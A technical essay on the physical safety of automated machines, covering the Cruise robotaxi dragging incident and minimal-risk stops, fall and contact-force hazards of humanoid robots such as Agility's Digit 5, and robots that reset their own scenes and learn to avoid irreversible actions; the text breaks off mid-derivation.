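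Two impacts came before the dragging, so it is harder to establish how much the dragging added to her injuries. Koopman has no doubt that the second movement made them much worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles was more cautious, writing that it "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

### What a minimal risk condition promises

Engineers call a movement like the pullover a *minimal-risk maneuver*. It is meant to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, a vehicle may reach this condition by stopping in its lane, leaving the active lanes or driving itself back to a depot.

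Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition need not be the least risky option available, despite its name. The definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It also covers only crashes. Dragging someone already under the car may not count as a new crash, so Cruise's pullover could have met the wording of the definition while injuring the pedestrian further. The British standards body's definition, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), is broader because it refers to the risk of "a collision or other loss".

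Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2022), identified another weakness. If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, then a badly designed system that can only stop in its lane always succeeds. He proposed separating the *attainable* condition, which the system can reach, from the *expected* condition, which a properly working system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected, because no driving system could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the system needs to find the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the system has still failed.

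Smith's proposal would make failures easier to recognise, but it would not by itself have prevented this one. He expects a vehicle to stop outside the active lanes unless its condition or the driving environment prevents it. That rule would have kept Cruise's car in place only if a person under the car counted as part of the driving environment and the system had detected that person.

Standards bodies have continued to work on how automated vehicles should stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) had already linked the choice of stop to the vehicle's surroundings and condition. A draft standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2023), set out minimum requirements and a classification for minimal-risk maneuvers, and ISO (2024) published the final version. Its first part covers stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane, which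 are simpler than a pullover. In December 2025, SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) added a taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. Shared terms help engineers and regulators specify what a vehicle should do, but the vehicle still has to determine which situation it is in.

### Stopping, pulling over, continuing slowly or waiting for a person

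No single response is safe everywhere. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a European glossary entry, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may do best to move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar may do best to halt at once. The table compares four possible responses.

| Response | Suits | Dangerous when |
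|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | A slow street, a possible injury, or sensors that no longer show the way ahead | Fast traffic is approaching from behind, or the vehicle is in a smoke-filled tunnel or beside a fire |
| Pull over | A vehicle that can still steer and has a clear shoulder beside it | Somebody is trapped under the vehicle, or a cyclist is passing on an unseen side |
| Continue slowly | A minor fault, or a place where stopping is hazardous | The brakes or forward sensors are failing, or somebody is trapped |
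| Wait for a person | A stable scene that the software cannot interpret | The danger grows faster than a person can respond, or the connection fails |

Whether it is safer to stop or continue can depend on the details. If smoke is filling a tunnel behind a vehicle, continuing slowly may be the only safe choice, and stopping would also block the people behind it. If a fire is ahead, continuing could be fatal. A vehicle that waits for a person to decide must still either stop or keep moving in the meantime. Some robots, such as legged robots that fall when they lose power, cannot stop safely in place.

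Cruise's system of degraded states shows how a manufacturer can build such choices into software. With a minor malfunction, the car could finish its trip under tighter limits and return for repair. With a more serious one, it would pull over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and if it lost all of it, it would stop quickly in its lane. Ranking responses by what the car can still do is sensible, but a car in perfect working order can have a person underneath it, so the car's condition cannot be the only basis for the ranking.

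Choosing well also doesn't require certainty. Suppose a car has stopped after a collision, and let *p* be the probability that somebody is trapped under it and *D* the harm that moving would do to them. Let *r* be the chance per second that another vehicle hits the stopped car, *C* the harm that this would cause, and *w* the number of seconds a remote operator needs to check the scene. Ignoring other costs, the car should wait if

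*pD* > *rwC*

If the two harms are equally bad, a 30-second wait is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 30*r*. On a quiet city street where *r* is one in 100,000, the threshold is 0.03 percent. On a dark motorway where *r* is one in 1,000, it is 3 percent. These rates are only illustrative, but with thresholds this low, the car's best guess about the impact was a poor basis for moving. Even if that guess had been right most of the time, the remaining chance of dragging somebody would have justified a short wait on a street with a 25 mph limit. The car could still have pulled over after waiting, whereas an injury from dragging somebody cannot be reversed.

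The crash therefore only partly supports the idea that a stop limits further harm if the system has accurate information about its state. Such information would have prevented the dragging, but so would staying put after the initial stop. That stop limited the harm although the software had misidentified the woman's location, and the final stop ended the dragging although the software had detected only a problem with the wheels. The software needed her correct location to decide whether to move again.

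In other situations, staying still requires just as much knowledge. A car that stops on a motorway has to allow for the traffic behind it. A robot arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table may keep crushing it if it holds its position, and may tear the skin if it pulls away sideways. A designer can make "stop and wait" the default only where standing still is known to be fairly safe, and only for robots that, when stopped, release or at least do not increase the force on a person.

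### The other driver's part in the crash

Cruise's defence was that the Nissan caused the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that it would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Luu notes that the police also considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault, although they cited the woman for a violation too. This is a good reason not to blame Cruise for her being in the lane, but it has little bearing on what the car did after it stopped. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

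Koopman also questions how well the robotaxi drove before the crash. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If she had noticed the Nissan and run back towards the pavement, the robotaxi would have had less time to stop than if it had waited for her to finish crossing.

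The strangeness of the event does not excuse the design either. A driverless car will eventually encounter collisions that its designers did not imagine, and many of them will begin with somebody else's mistake. After a meeting with state regulators the day after the crash, Cruise employees called questions about anticipating such a collision an "insane hypothetical", though one had just happened. Koopman argues that developers should not let their own sense of what is plausible override systematic safety analysis.

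### The recall and what Cruise changed

Cruise kept its fleet driving for more than three weeks with a software defect that could have injured someone else. According to Luu, safety and engineering staff asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer refused. The company paused driverless operation only on 26 October, two days after California suspended its driverless permits for failing to disclose the dragging.

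Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, as recall 23E086, estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise reached this estimate after spending about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations. The tenfold range shows how uncertain the company was, and the estimate depends on how well its simulations reproduced a very unusual event.

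Even a failure this rare matters for a large fleet. The recall covered 950 units of the driving software. If each had driven 100 miles a day, an assumed figure, the fleet would have covered 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. The chance of at least one recurrence in three more weeks of driving would have been about 2 to 18 percent. A company could drive millions of test miles without encountering a failure that could injure someone within months of a full launch.

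Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and selects the car's response. It stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It installed the new version on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before returning those cars to service. Cruise did not specify in the filing whether the update located impacts more accurately or made the car stay put in more cases. Better location would leave the car dependent on a correct diagnosis, while staying put in more cases would also protect people whom its sensors missed.

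In a statement accompanying the investigation, Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and announced a new chief safety officer post and closer supervision by General Motors. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its staff. Before the crash, as Cruise raced to expand to other cities, Vogt had dismissed internal concerns about whether its processes were robust enough.

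NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025. Of 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. When the investigation closed, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was running on public roads, so the claim that the update would have kept the car stationary rests mainly on Cruise's own analysis.

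## Agility's humanoid and contact-force limits: hardware that makes errors less harmful

Some protections work even when the software misreads the scene, as Cruise's software did. If a robot's arms are light, padded and too weak to crush a hand, a wrong movement does less damage. Engineers call a machine *intrinsically safe* to the extent that its physical construction limits the harm it can do. Such construction can turn what would have been a fracture into a bruise, which heals, though it doesn't make an injury reversible.

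This approach is hard to apply to humanoid robots because they are heavy and stay upright only while their motors balance them. On 15 September 2026, the Oregon company Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*).

### What Digit 5 does when somebody approaches

Digit 5 is a two-legged warehouse robot that weighs 129 kg, stands 1.81 metres tall and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. It detects people with cameras and other sensors, and signals its movements with lights and sounds. If somebody comes too close, a separate safety controller triggers a protective response, which Agility describes as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches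 in Fear*). TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* explains that the robot moves aside or stands still when a person is some way off, and may fold its legs and sit when the person comes very near. Agility's promotional video shows it dropping to its knees when somebody walks round a corner.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* defines *cooperative safety* as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance" without barriers. This definition includes separation but no guarantee that contact would be harmless. Robot engineers distinguish between slowing or stopping a robot as a person approaches and limiting the force of any contact. Digit 5 relies mainly on separation, so its safety depends on its sensors and software detecting people in time.

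Outside checks have so far covered an easier problem, a robot that works behind barriers. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed an inspection at a customer's site by a test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* dates the inspection to November 2025, and Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* identifies the robot as Digit 4. That model cannot detect people, so the inspection is no evidence that Digit 5 can detect them. Agility expects Digit 5 to carry the European CE mark, and its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, described the robot's computer as part of a safety case that the company was still building. In an earlier interview, McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility had already called cooperative safety a hard problem that it had solved.

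Experience with the older robots is also too limited to settle the matter. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that an earlier Digit's safety controller met performance level d, a rating that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Even at one failure per million hours, the expected number in 65,000 hours would be only 0.065, so a clean record over that time could not confirm the rating. The rating also covers only failures of the controller, not errors such as the cameras missing a person.

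Agility has a commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

### Why cutting power makes a humanoid fall

An industrial arm's emergency stop usually cuts power to its motors. Brakes clamp the joints, and the arm stays in place because its base is bolted to the floor. A humanoid is not bolted down. Its feet cover a small area and its centre of mass is high above them, so its motors constantly make small corrections to keep it upright.

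A simple model shows how little time there is once the corrections end. Treat the robot as a mass at height *h* on a rigid leg. If it leans by a small angle θ₀ when the motors stop, the lean after *t* seconds is

θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*/τ), with τ = √(*h*/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². With *h* at 0.9 metres, τ is 0.3 seconds, and a lean of one degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. A real humanoid would probably collapse sooner, because its knees would fold.

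Agility discovered this hazard when its own safety equipment created a danger, as Cruise's pullover had. The third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but a communication fault between the controller and the robot made the robot fall, a risk they had not accounted for.

Agility's solution was to put a safety computer inside the robot and change how it stops. A *category 0* stop removes power at once, while a *category 1* stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest and then removes power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Digit's motors stay powered until it can stop without falling over. Agility uses the same stop when the robot loses communication.

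A category 1 stop works only while the battery, the motors and the balancing software still work. If a hip motor has failed, the robot may fall whichever stop the operator chooses. A person who presses the button because the robot is moving dangerously must also wait for it to come to a controlled stop. The designer has to choose between a short period of continued motion and a near-certain fall.

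### Crouching, kneeling and wheels

The energy that a falling robot releases is

*E* = *mgh*

where *m* is its mass and *h* is now the distance that its centre of mass drops. Agility's robot weighs 129 kg. If its centre of mass sinks from 0.9 metres to 0.2 metres as it topples, the fall releases 129 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 890 joules. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas weighs 90 kg and stands 1.9 metres tall, according to Boston Dynamics (2026), and would release about 620 joules over the same drop.

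Lowering the body before cutting power reduces the drop *h*. The energies in the table are for a 129 kg robot. The drops are assumed, because the true values depend on how the robot's mass is distributed.

| Posture | Assumed drop | Energy of a fall | Stable without power? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.7 m | 890 J | No | Motors must keep balancing |
| Crouching on the feet | 0.4 m | 510 J | Only if the joints lock and the feet support the load | The folding legs can pinch |
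| Kneeling or sitting low | 0.2 m | 250 J | Usually, if the base of support is wide | Takes time, and blocks the aisle |
| Wheeled base | Depends on the design | Low if the heavy parts sit low | Yes, on a level floor with brakes | No stairs, and wheels can run over feet |

Kneeling also lets the robot switch off its motors entirely, but it has to finish kneeling before the person arrives. If kneeling takes two seconds (an assumed figure), someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. The robot would have to detect them at least that far away, and further if detection takes time. Around a blind corner, such as the one in Agility's video, it may not be able to. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, makes the general point that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot copes with rare, messy situations.

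A wheeled base removes most of the problem. The robot can still tip if it decelerates faster than about *gb*/*h*, where *b* is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front edge of the wheels and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. With *b* at 0.3 metres and *h* at 0.6 metres, the limit is 4.9 m/s², more than twice the braking assumed for the walking-pace robot earlier. Lifting a heavy box to a high shelf raises *h* and lowers the limit.

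Ars Technica's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* reports that Rodney Brooks, a founder of iRobot, became reluctant to stand near walking robots after a close encounter with a falling Digit. He expects practical "humanoids" to roll on wheels. His reasoning about falls is sound for flat warehouse floors, where legs offer little advantage over wheels. The case for legs is stronger where there are steps, or where a tall robot has to work in a space too narrow for a wide base.

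### How construction softens an impact

A moving arm carries the energy

*E* = ½*mv*²

where *v* is its speed and *m* its *effective mass* at the point of contact. The effective mass is how heavy the arm feels to whatever it hits there, and it is usually less than the arm's total mass, because the parts near the shoulder move more slowly than the hand. For a uniform rod that swings about one end, it is a third of the rod's mass at the tip.

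Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* describes a light arm for a four-legged robot, with a mass of 8 kg including the gripper. A rule of thumb in the robot-safety standards estimates an arm's effective mass in a collision as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the full load, which gives 4 kg for this arm when empty. Its kinetic energy is then 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 200 joules at its top speed of 10 metres per second, because kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed.

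If this arm were mounted on a robot as heavy as Digit 5, a touch from the arm at 1 metre per second would involve 2 joules, while a fall of the whole robot would involve about 890 joules, more than 400 times as much. The floor and the robot's frame would absorb some of the energy of a fall onto a person. But the robot might then come to rest on them with much of its 1,265-newton weight, and a lighter arm would do almost nothing to reduce either danger.

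The force of a blow depends on how quickly the contact stops it. If a spring of stiffness *k* stands for the padding and the flesh together, all the energy goes into compressing it, and

½*μv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), so *F* = *v*√(*μk*)

Here *F* is the peak force and *μ* combines the effective masses of the robot, *m*ᵣ, and of the body part, *m*ₕ:

*μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

The formula shows what each design measure achieves.

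- Halving the speed halves the force.
- Padding that reduces the combined stiffness to a quarter also halves it. Padding spreads the force over a larger area as well, which lowers the pressure.
- Lower moving mass helps most when the body part is heavy or cannot move away. Designers achieve it by putting motors near the shoulder and driving the hand through belts or cables.
- A compliant joint has a spring, or a motor that gives way easily, between the drive and the arm. Gears make this more important than it sounds. A gearbox with a ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies the motor's own rotational inertia by 10,000 as felt from outside, so a small motor can make a light arm hit like a heavy one. A spring separates the two for the first moments of an impact.
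- Weak motors, or a clutch that slips, limit how hard the arm can keep pushing after the impact, which matters when it has trapped somebody.

A compliant, springy arm is harder to position accurately, and its spring can release stored energy suddenly. Setting limits in software also loses some of the appeal of intrinsic safety, because a software speed limit depends on the control program, while a motor that cannot turn fast needs no such restraint.

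### Limits based on pain and bruises

ISO, the international standards body, published contact limits for robots in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. In 2025 it added them to ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. The limits are based on two kinds of evidence.

For pressure, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a blunt probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, increasing the load until each person first reported pain. The specification uses the 75th percentile for each place, so about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below the permitted pressure. For force, a separate review used 188 published sources to estimate when a blow causes a minor injury such as a bruise.

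The limits depend on whether contact is *quasi-static*, where a body part is trapped between the robot and something solid, or *transient*, where the person can recoil. For most of the body, the transient limit is twice the quasi-static one. The specification does not double the limit for the head and face, which a robot is not supposed to strike at all.

The table applies the force formula to two cases, using the specification's mass and stiffness values for each body part. In the first, the light arm makes contact while carrying nothing, with an effective mass of 4 kg. In the second, a 129 kg walking robot bumps into somebody with its whole mass behind the contact.

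| Body part | Limit when trapped | Limit for a brief blow | Highest speed, light arm | Highest speed, whole robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.93 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 1.18 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 1.42 m/s | 1.32 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 0.54 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

To stay within the limit for the chest, the arm must move at less than a tenth of its top speed, and the whole robot at about a fifth of walking pace. The robot's mass makes little difference to a free hand, because the hand is so light that the robot pushes it away. A hand caught against a shelf cannot move away, so the limit for trapping applies. The light arm's gripper closes with up to 130 newtons, just under that limit.

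These limits are useful because an engineer can check them with a sensor at a particular workplace. But the volunteers were healthy adults, so the pressure limits are weak guidance for a robot that might bump into a small child or a frail old person. Staying below the limits still prevents most lasting injury, because pain usually begins well before tissue is damaged.

The contact-force limits assume that the robot is under control, so they don't cover a falling humanoid. A fall releases hundreds of times the 1.6 joules that correspond to the chest limit. ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively. TecnoAndroid reports that it is in committee review, after which 89 member countries may vote on it. New Market Pitch expects ratification in three to four years. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and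 found a lag between the technology and the safety standards that researchers use.

### Crash tests with robots from 15 to 2,500 kilograms

Pain studies stop long before serious injury, so Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used methods from car safety. In *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2008), they drove several robots weighing between about 15 and 2,500 kg into a mechanical model of a human head at different speeds. They calculated the Head Injury Criterion, which carmakers use to estimate the risk of serious head injury from how sharply the head accelerates.

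If the head was free to move, a blow at up to about 2 metres per second did not reach dangerous values by this measure, however heavy the robot was. This is because *μ* can never exceed the mass of the head, about 4.4 kg, so beyond a certain point extra robot mass hardly adds to the energy of the blow. The table gives this energy at 2 metres per second, next to the robot's full energy, all of which the head may have to absorb if it is against a wall.

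| Effective mass of the robot | Head free to move | Head against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 4 J | 8 J |
| 20 kg | 7 J | 40 J |
| 129 kg | 9 J | 258 J |
| 2,500 kg | 9 J | 5,000 J |

In the second part of the study, Haddadin and colleagues examined impacts that clamp the person, which were far more dangerous. The robot's mass mattered greatly in these impacts, so they concluded that designers should reduce a robot's weight. The result for a free head is limited because the Head Injury Criterion does not measure broken facial bones or cuts.

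Neither result is very reassuring about falling humanoids. If a rigid rod as tall as Digit 5 topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 7.3 metres per second (√(3*gL*), where *L* is the height). That is well above the speed at which mass stopped mattering, and the floor would prevent a person lying under the robot from moving away with the impact.

### Deaths, severe injuries and the humanoid incidents of 2026

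The accident record comes almost entirely from older industrial machines. Layne (2023), in *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 83 percent of them, and in 78 percent a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many of these workers were maintaining the robot at the time. Barriers had therefore often failed to protect workers whose job took them inside, and limits on force would help these workers most.

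In *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched reports that employers must send to OSHA after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay.

| Type of robot, 2015–2022 | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

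The injuries to legs and feet show that a stable wheeled base can also be heavy and low enough to hit or run over somebody. Neither study can give an injury rate per hour of robot work near people, because nobody counted those hours. Both also leave out most minor injuries and end before companies deployed humanoids in any number.

Evidence about humanoids is still mostly anecdotal. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* describes two incidents from 2026. In one, in China, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The robot finished with something like a bow or a martial-arts pose. The robot had a remote control, so it could evidently take commands from a person. The closing pose suggests a programmed routine, but the report does not establish who or what started the kick.

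The other incident happened in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, where a humanoid called Syoma greeted and advised customers. After a man pushed it, the robot walked towards him and made movements like kicks until staff stopped it. The footage does not show whether the movements came from its programming, a reaction to the push or a remote operator.

Neither incident is therefore evidence that an AI model decided to attack somebody. A robot can kick just as hard whether the command comes from a careless operator or a faulty program, which is an argument for hardware limits that apply in both cases. Agility writes that companies whose robots bump into or strike people in demonstrations have not prioritised safety. It competes with those companies, but its own robots have worked behind barriers.

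### Knives, boiling water and weak robots

Contact limits assume that the robot itself causes any injury, but the danger may come from an object it is holding. A knife that presses with 10 newtons, a small fraction of the force limit, on one square millimetre exerts 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, several times the pressure permitted anywhere on the body. In *Soft-Tissue Injury in Robotics* (2010), Haddadin and colleagues had a lightweight arm drive knives, scissors and a screwdriver into pig tissue. The arm could cause deep wounds when it did not react to contact. The wounds were much shallower when a controller detected the collision and stopped the arm, but that protection again depends on sensors and software.

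A force-limited arm can also scald somebody without touching them, as in the earlier example of the hot water. If it drops a 12 kg child from one metre, the fall releases about 118 joules, however slowly the arm was moving. The arm's weakness can itself cause the drop, because a joint that gives way whenever it meets resistance protects a trapped finger but may let go of a load. A robot that carries people therefore needs a grip that holds when the power fails.

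Weak robots also do less work. Lifting 22.7 kg, as Digit 5 can, takes an upward force of at least 223 newtons, so a robot whose whole body could never push with more than the 140 newtons permitted against a trapped chest could not do it. A strong robot can still limit its force when it touches a person, but it must then detect that the resistance comes from a person and not from a box. Slow robots also do less work in a given time. At 0.93 metres per second, the light arm takes about eleven times as long to cover a given distance as it does at top speed.

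Developers can let a foundation model experiment more freely if the robot is light, slow and unable to topple, and handles only harmless objects. Its errors will then mostly break cheap things or leave bruises. To run the same model in a 129 kg humanoid carrying a full load, they need evidence that the robot reliably detects people and keeps its balance, since its hardware offers much less protection if either fails.

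## Robots that retry and reset their own scene

When a light robot arm misses a cup, the cup usually stays standing and the robot can reach for it again. Several laboratories now run robots for hours this way, with the robot putting the objects back after each attempt. Their results show that robots can retry physical actions, at least with drawers, blocks and plastic vegetables. How well these results apply to a kitchen with glassware and children depends on how often a failed attempt does damage that the robot can't reverse.

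### A second policy that puts things back

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each trial normally starts from the same arrangement of objects, so on a real robot somebody has to rebuild that arrangement every time. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, pointed out that learning stops while the robot waits. They trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy returns the robot and the objects to their starting positions.

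The reset policy also limits what the forward policy may do. Before each action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards, which in the simplest version means the probability of returning to the start. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. This is called an *early abort*. As the reset policy improves, the robot can explore further from the start. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the program treats the state as irrecoverable and requests a *hard reset*, in which a person restores the scene.

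Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. An arm that pushed a puck to a target eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many hard resets. A robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many as with the usual training. Resetting also let a program practice from the starting position. A program trained without any resets to catch a ball in a cup kept the ball once it had caught it, so it never learned to make the catch from the start.

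The program can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. This weakness matters more on real robots. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

The underlying rule, "Don't Do Things You Can't Undo", is older. Gavšin (2011), in *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, applied it only as a backup, for situations where the designer had given the robot no specific instruction. In one version, the robot simulated an action and calculated how hard it would be to undo. The robot could then push an obstacle aside if it was able to push it back, which let it cover more of the floor.

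### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues define the *degree of reversibility* of an action *a* in a state *s* as the highest probability, over all possible policies, of returning to *s* after taking *a*. This is generally hard to calculate exactly, so they trained a neural network on the easier task of predicting which of two observations came first.

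*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates the idea with a glass and a rubber ball dropped from table height. The shattered glass always comes after the whole one, so the network can order the two images with certainty. The ball bounces back up, so an image of it on the floor is as likely to come before an image of it in the air as after. The network's high confidence about the order therefore suggests that a change is irreversible, so nobody has to label actions as reversible or not.

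Let *ψ*(*s*′, *s*) be the probability that *s* comes after *s*′ when both occur in the same recording. The estimate for an action is the average of this probability over the states *s*′ to which the action may lead:

*φ̄*(*s*, *a*) = E[*ψ*(*s*′, *s*)]

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this value is at least half the probability of returning under the robot's current policy. A value near zero therefore means that the action is hard to reverse under that policy.

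A designer can use the estimate to penalise irreversible actions or to block them. Blocking worked well in a simulated balancing task, where a program that otherwise chose actions at random kept a pole upright for all 50,000 steps. Standard learning programs typically managed fewer than 3,000. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes through a warehouse, only about 1 percent of actions are irreversible, but blocking them all would make about half the levels impossible. A program that was only penalised for them solved almost all the levels.

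If a robot always visits the sink before the table, the network may classify going from the table to the sink as impossible, so the training data have to include varied behaviour. Averaging over outcomes also hides rare accidents. If carrying a glass is freely reversible, with an estimate of 0.5, except that one carry in a thousand breaks the glass, the estimate falls only to 0.4995, too close to 0.5 for any practical threshold to separate the two. An engineer therefore has to find the probability of breakage separately, as with the definition by Canonaco and colleagues.

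### Three experiments on real robots

For *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations where a small robot arm tests other developers' control models around the clock. The tasks are opening and closing a drawer, moving a plastic eggplant between a sink and a basket, and folding a cloth. After each trial, one model classifies the attempt as a success or failure from a camera image, and another, trained on about 100 human demonstrations, resets the scene. If repeated resets fail, the system messages a person on call.

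In *From Rollout to Reset*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated resets for longer tasks, such as opening a drawer, putting a lemon inside and closing it. Such a task can stop at any step and leave the scene in many different arrangements. Their system, HALTER, therefore plans each reset from a small library of separately learned skills. It also records where objects go during the trial, because no camera can show afterwards whether the lemon is in the closed drawer.

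In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote the reset programs for up to eight two-armed robots, then improved the robots' control software by running experiments on them.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Drawer in the long run; also eggplant and cloth | Four multi-step tasks with a drawer or a toy-sized kitchen scene | Pushing a block, inserting pins and graphics processors, cutting a zip tie |
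| Length of run | 24 hours, about 850 trials | 100 trials, about 3.4 hours at the average pace | About 40 minutes for pins and 2 hours for the block, with eight robots |
| Success | 47 of 50 eggplant trials reset and scored correctly | Scene restored after 76% of trials | 99% of tasks, with eight retries allowed |
| Human rescues | 3 | 25 | Described as running without people after set-up |
| What interrupted it | Misplaced objects and failed motors | A reset step without the expected effect, or a wrong final scene | Leaving the safe range of movement, which triggered an automatic reset |

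In the 24-hour run, a person had to help about once in 280 trials, for about a minute each time. But when Jiang and colleagues tried Zhou and colleagues' approach on their own longer tasks, with a different arm and newly trained reset models, a person had to help in 46 of 100 trials. When they changed the goals but kept the same objects, those reset models restored the scene in only 1.3 percent of trials, compared with 74.7 percent for HALTER. The rate of human help on one set of tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on even slightly different tasks on the same table.

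The 99 percent that Xiao and colleagues report is the share of tasks that the robot completed within the permitted retries. With eight independent attempts, a robot that succeeded only 44 percent of the time would reach the same figure. Xiao and colleagues note that their attempts are not independent, because the robot observes each failure before it tries again. Their result is good evidence that the robots recover from failures, but it doesn't establish how often a single attempt fails.

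### What a reset restores

An automatic reset is a form of compensation because it brings the scene to a state equivalent to the earlier one, not identical to it. In HALTER, the starting state is a list of relations, such as "the lemon is on the plate and the plate is on the table". Another trial can begin once these relations hold, even if the objects' exact positions have changed.

Resetting the scene also doesn't restore the robot's own condition. In an 11-hour test by Zhou and colleagues, the drawer was back in its place for each attempt, but the measured performance of an unchanged control model dropped after about 8 hours, probably because the arm's motors had overheated. The team now pauses for 20 minutes every 6 hours to let the motors cool.

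A robot that is collecting training data may not need to restore the original arrangement. *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that undoes its steps in reverse order, removing the last block it stacked first. If the reset fails, the system keeps the data from the successful first half and plans a new task from the altered scene. This fallback doesn't help a householder who wants the vase back on its shelf.

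Industrial assembly allows more exact reversal. *Reversible Execution for Robustness in Embodied AI and Industrial Robots* describes assembly robots whose programs can run backwards as well as forwards. This suits parts that fit together and come apart again, but it wouldn't help with parts that are glued.

### The chance of eventual success

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, ends in an irrecoverable state with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves the robot free to try again. The chance of another try is then *r* = 1 − *p* − *q*. The robot succeeds on the first attempt with probability *p*, on the second with probability *rp*, on the third with probability *r*²*p*, and so on. Adding these up gives

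*p* + *rp* + *r*²*p* + … = *p*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(*p* + *q*)

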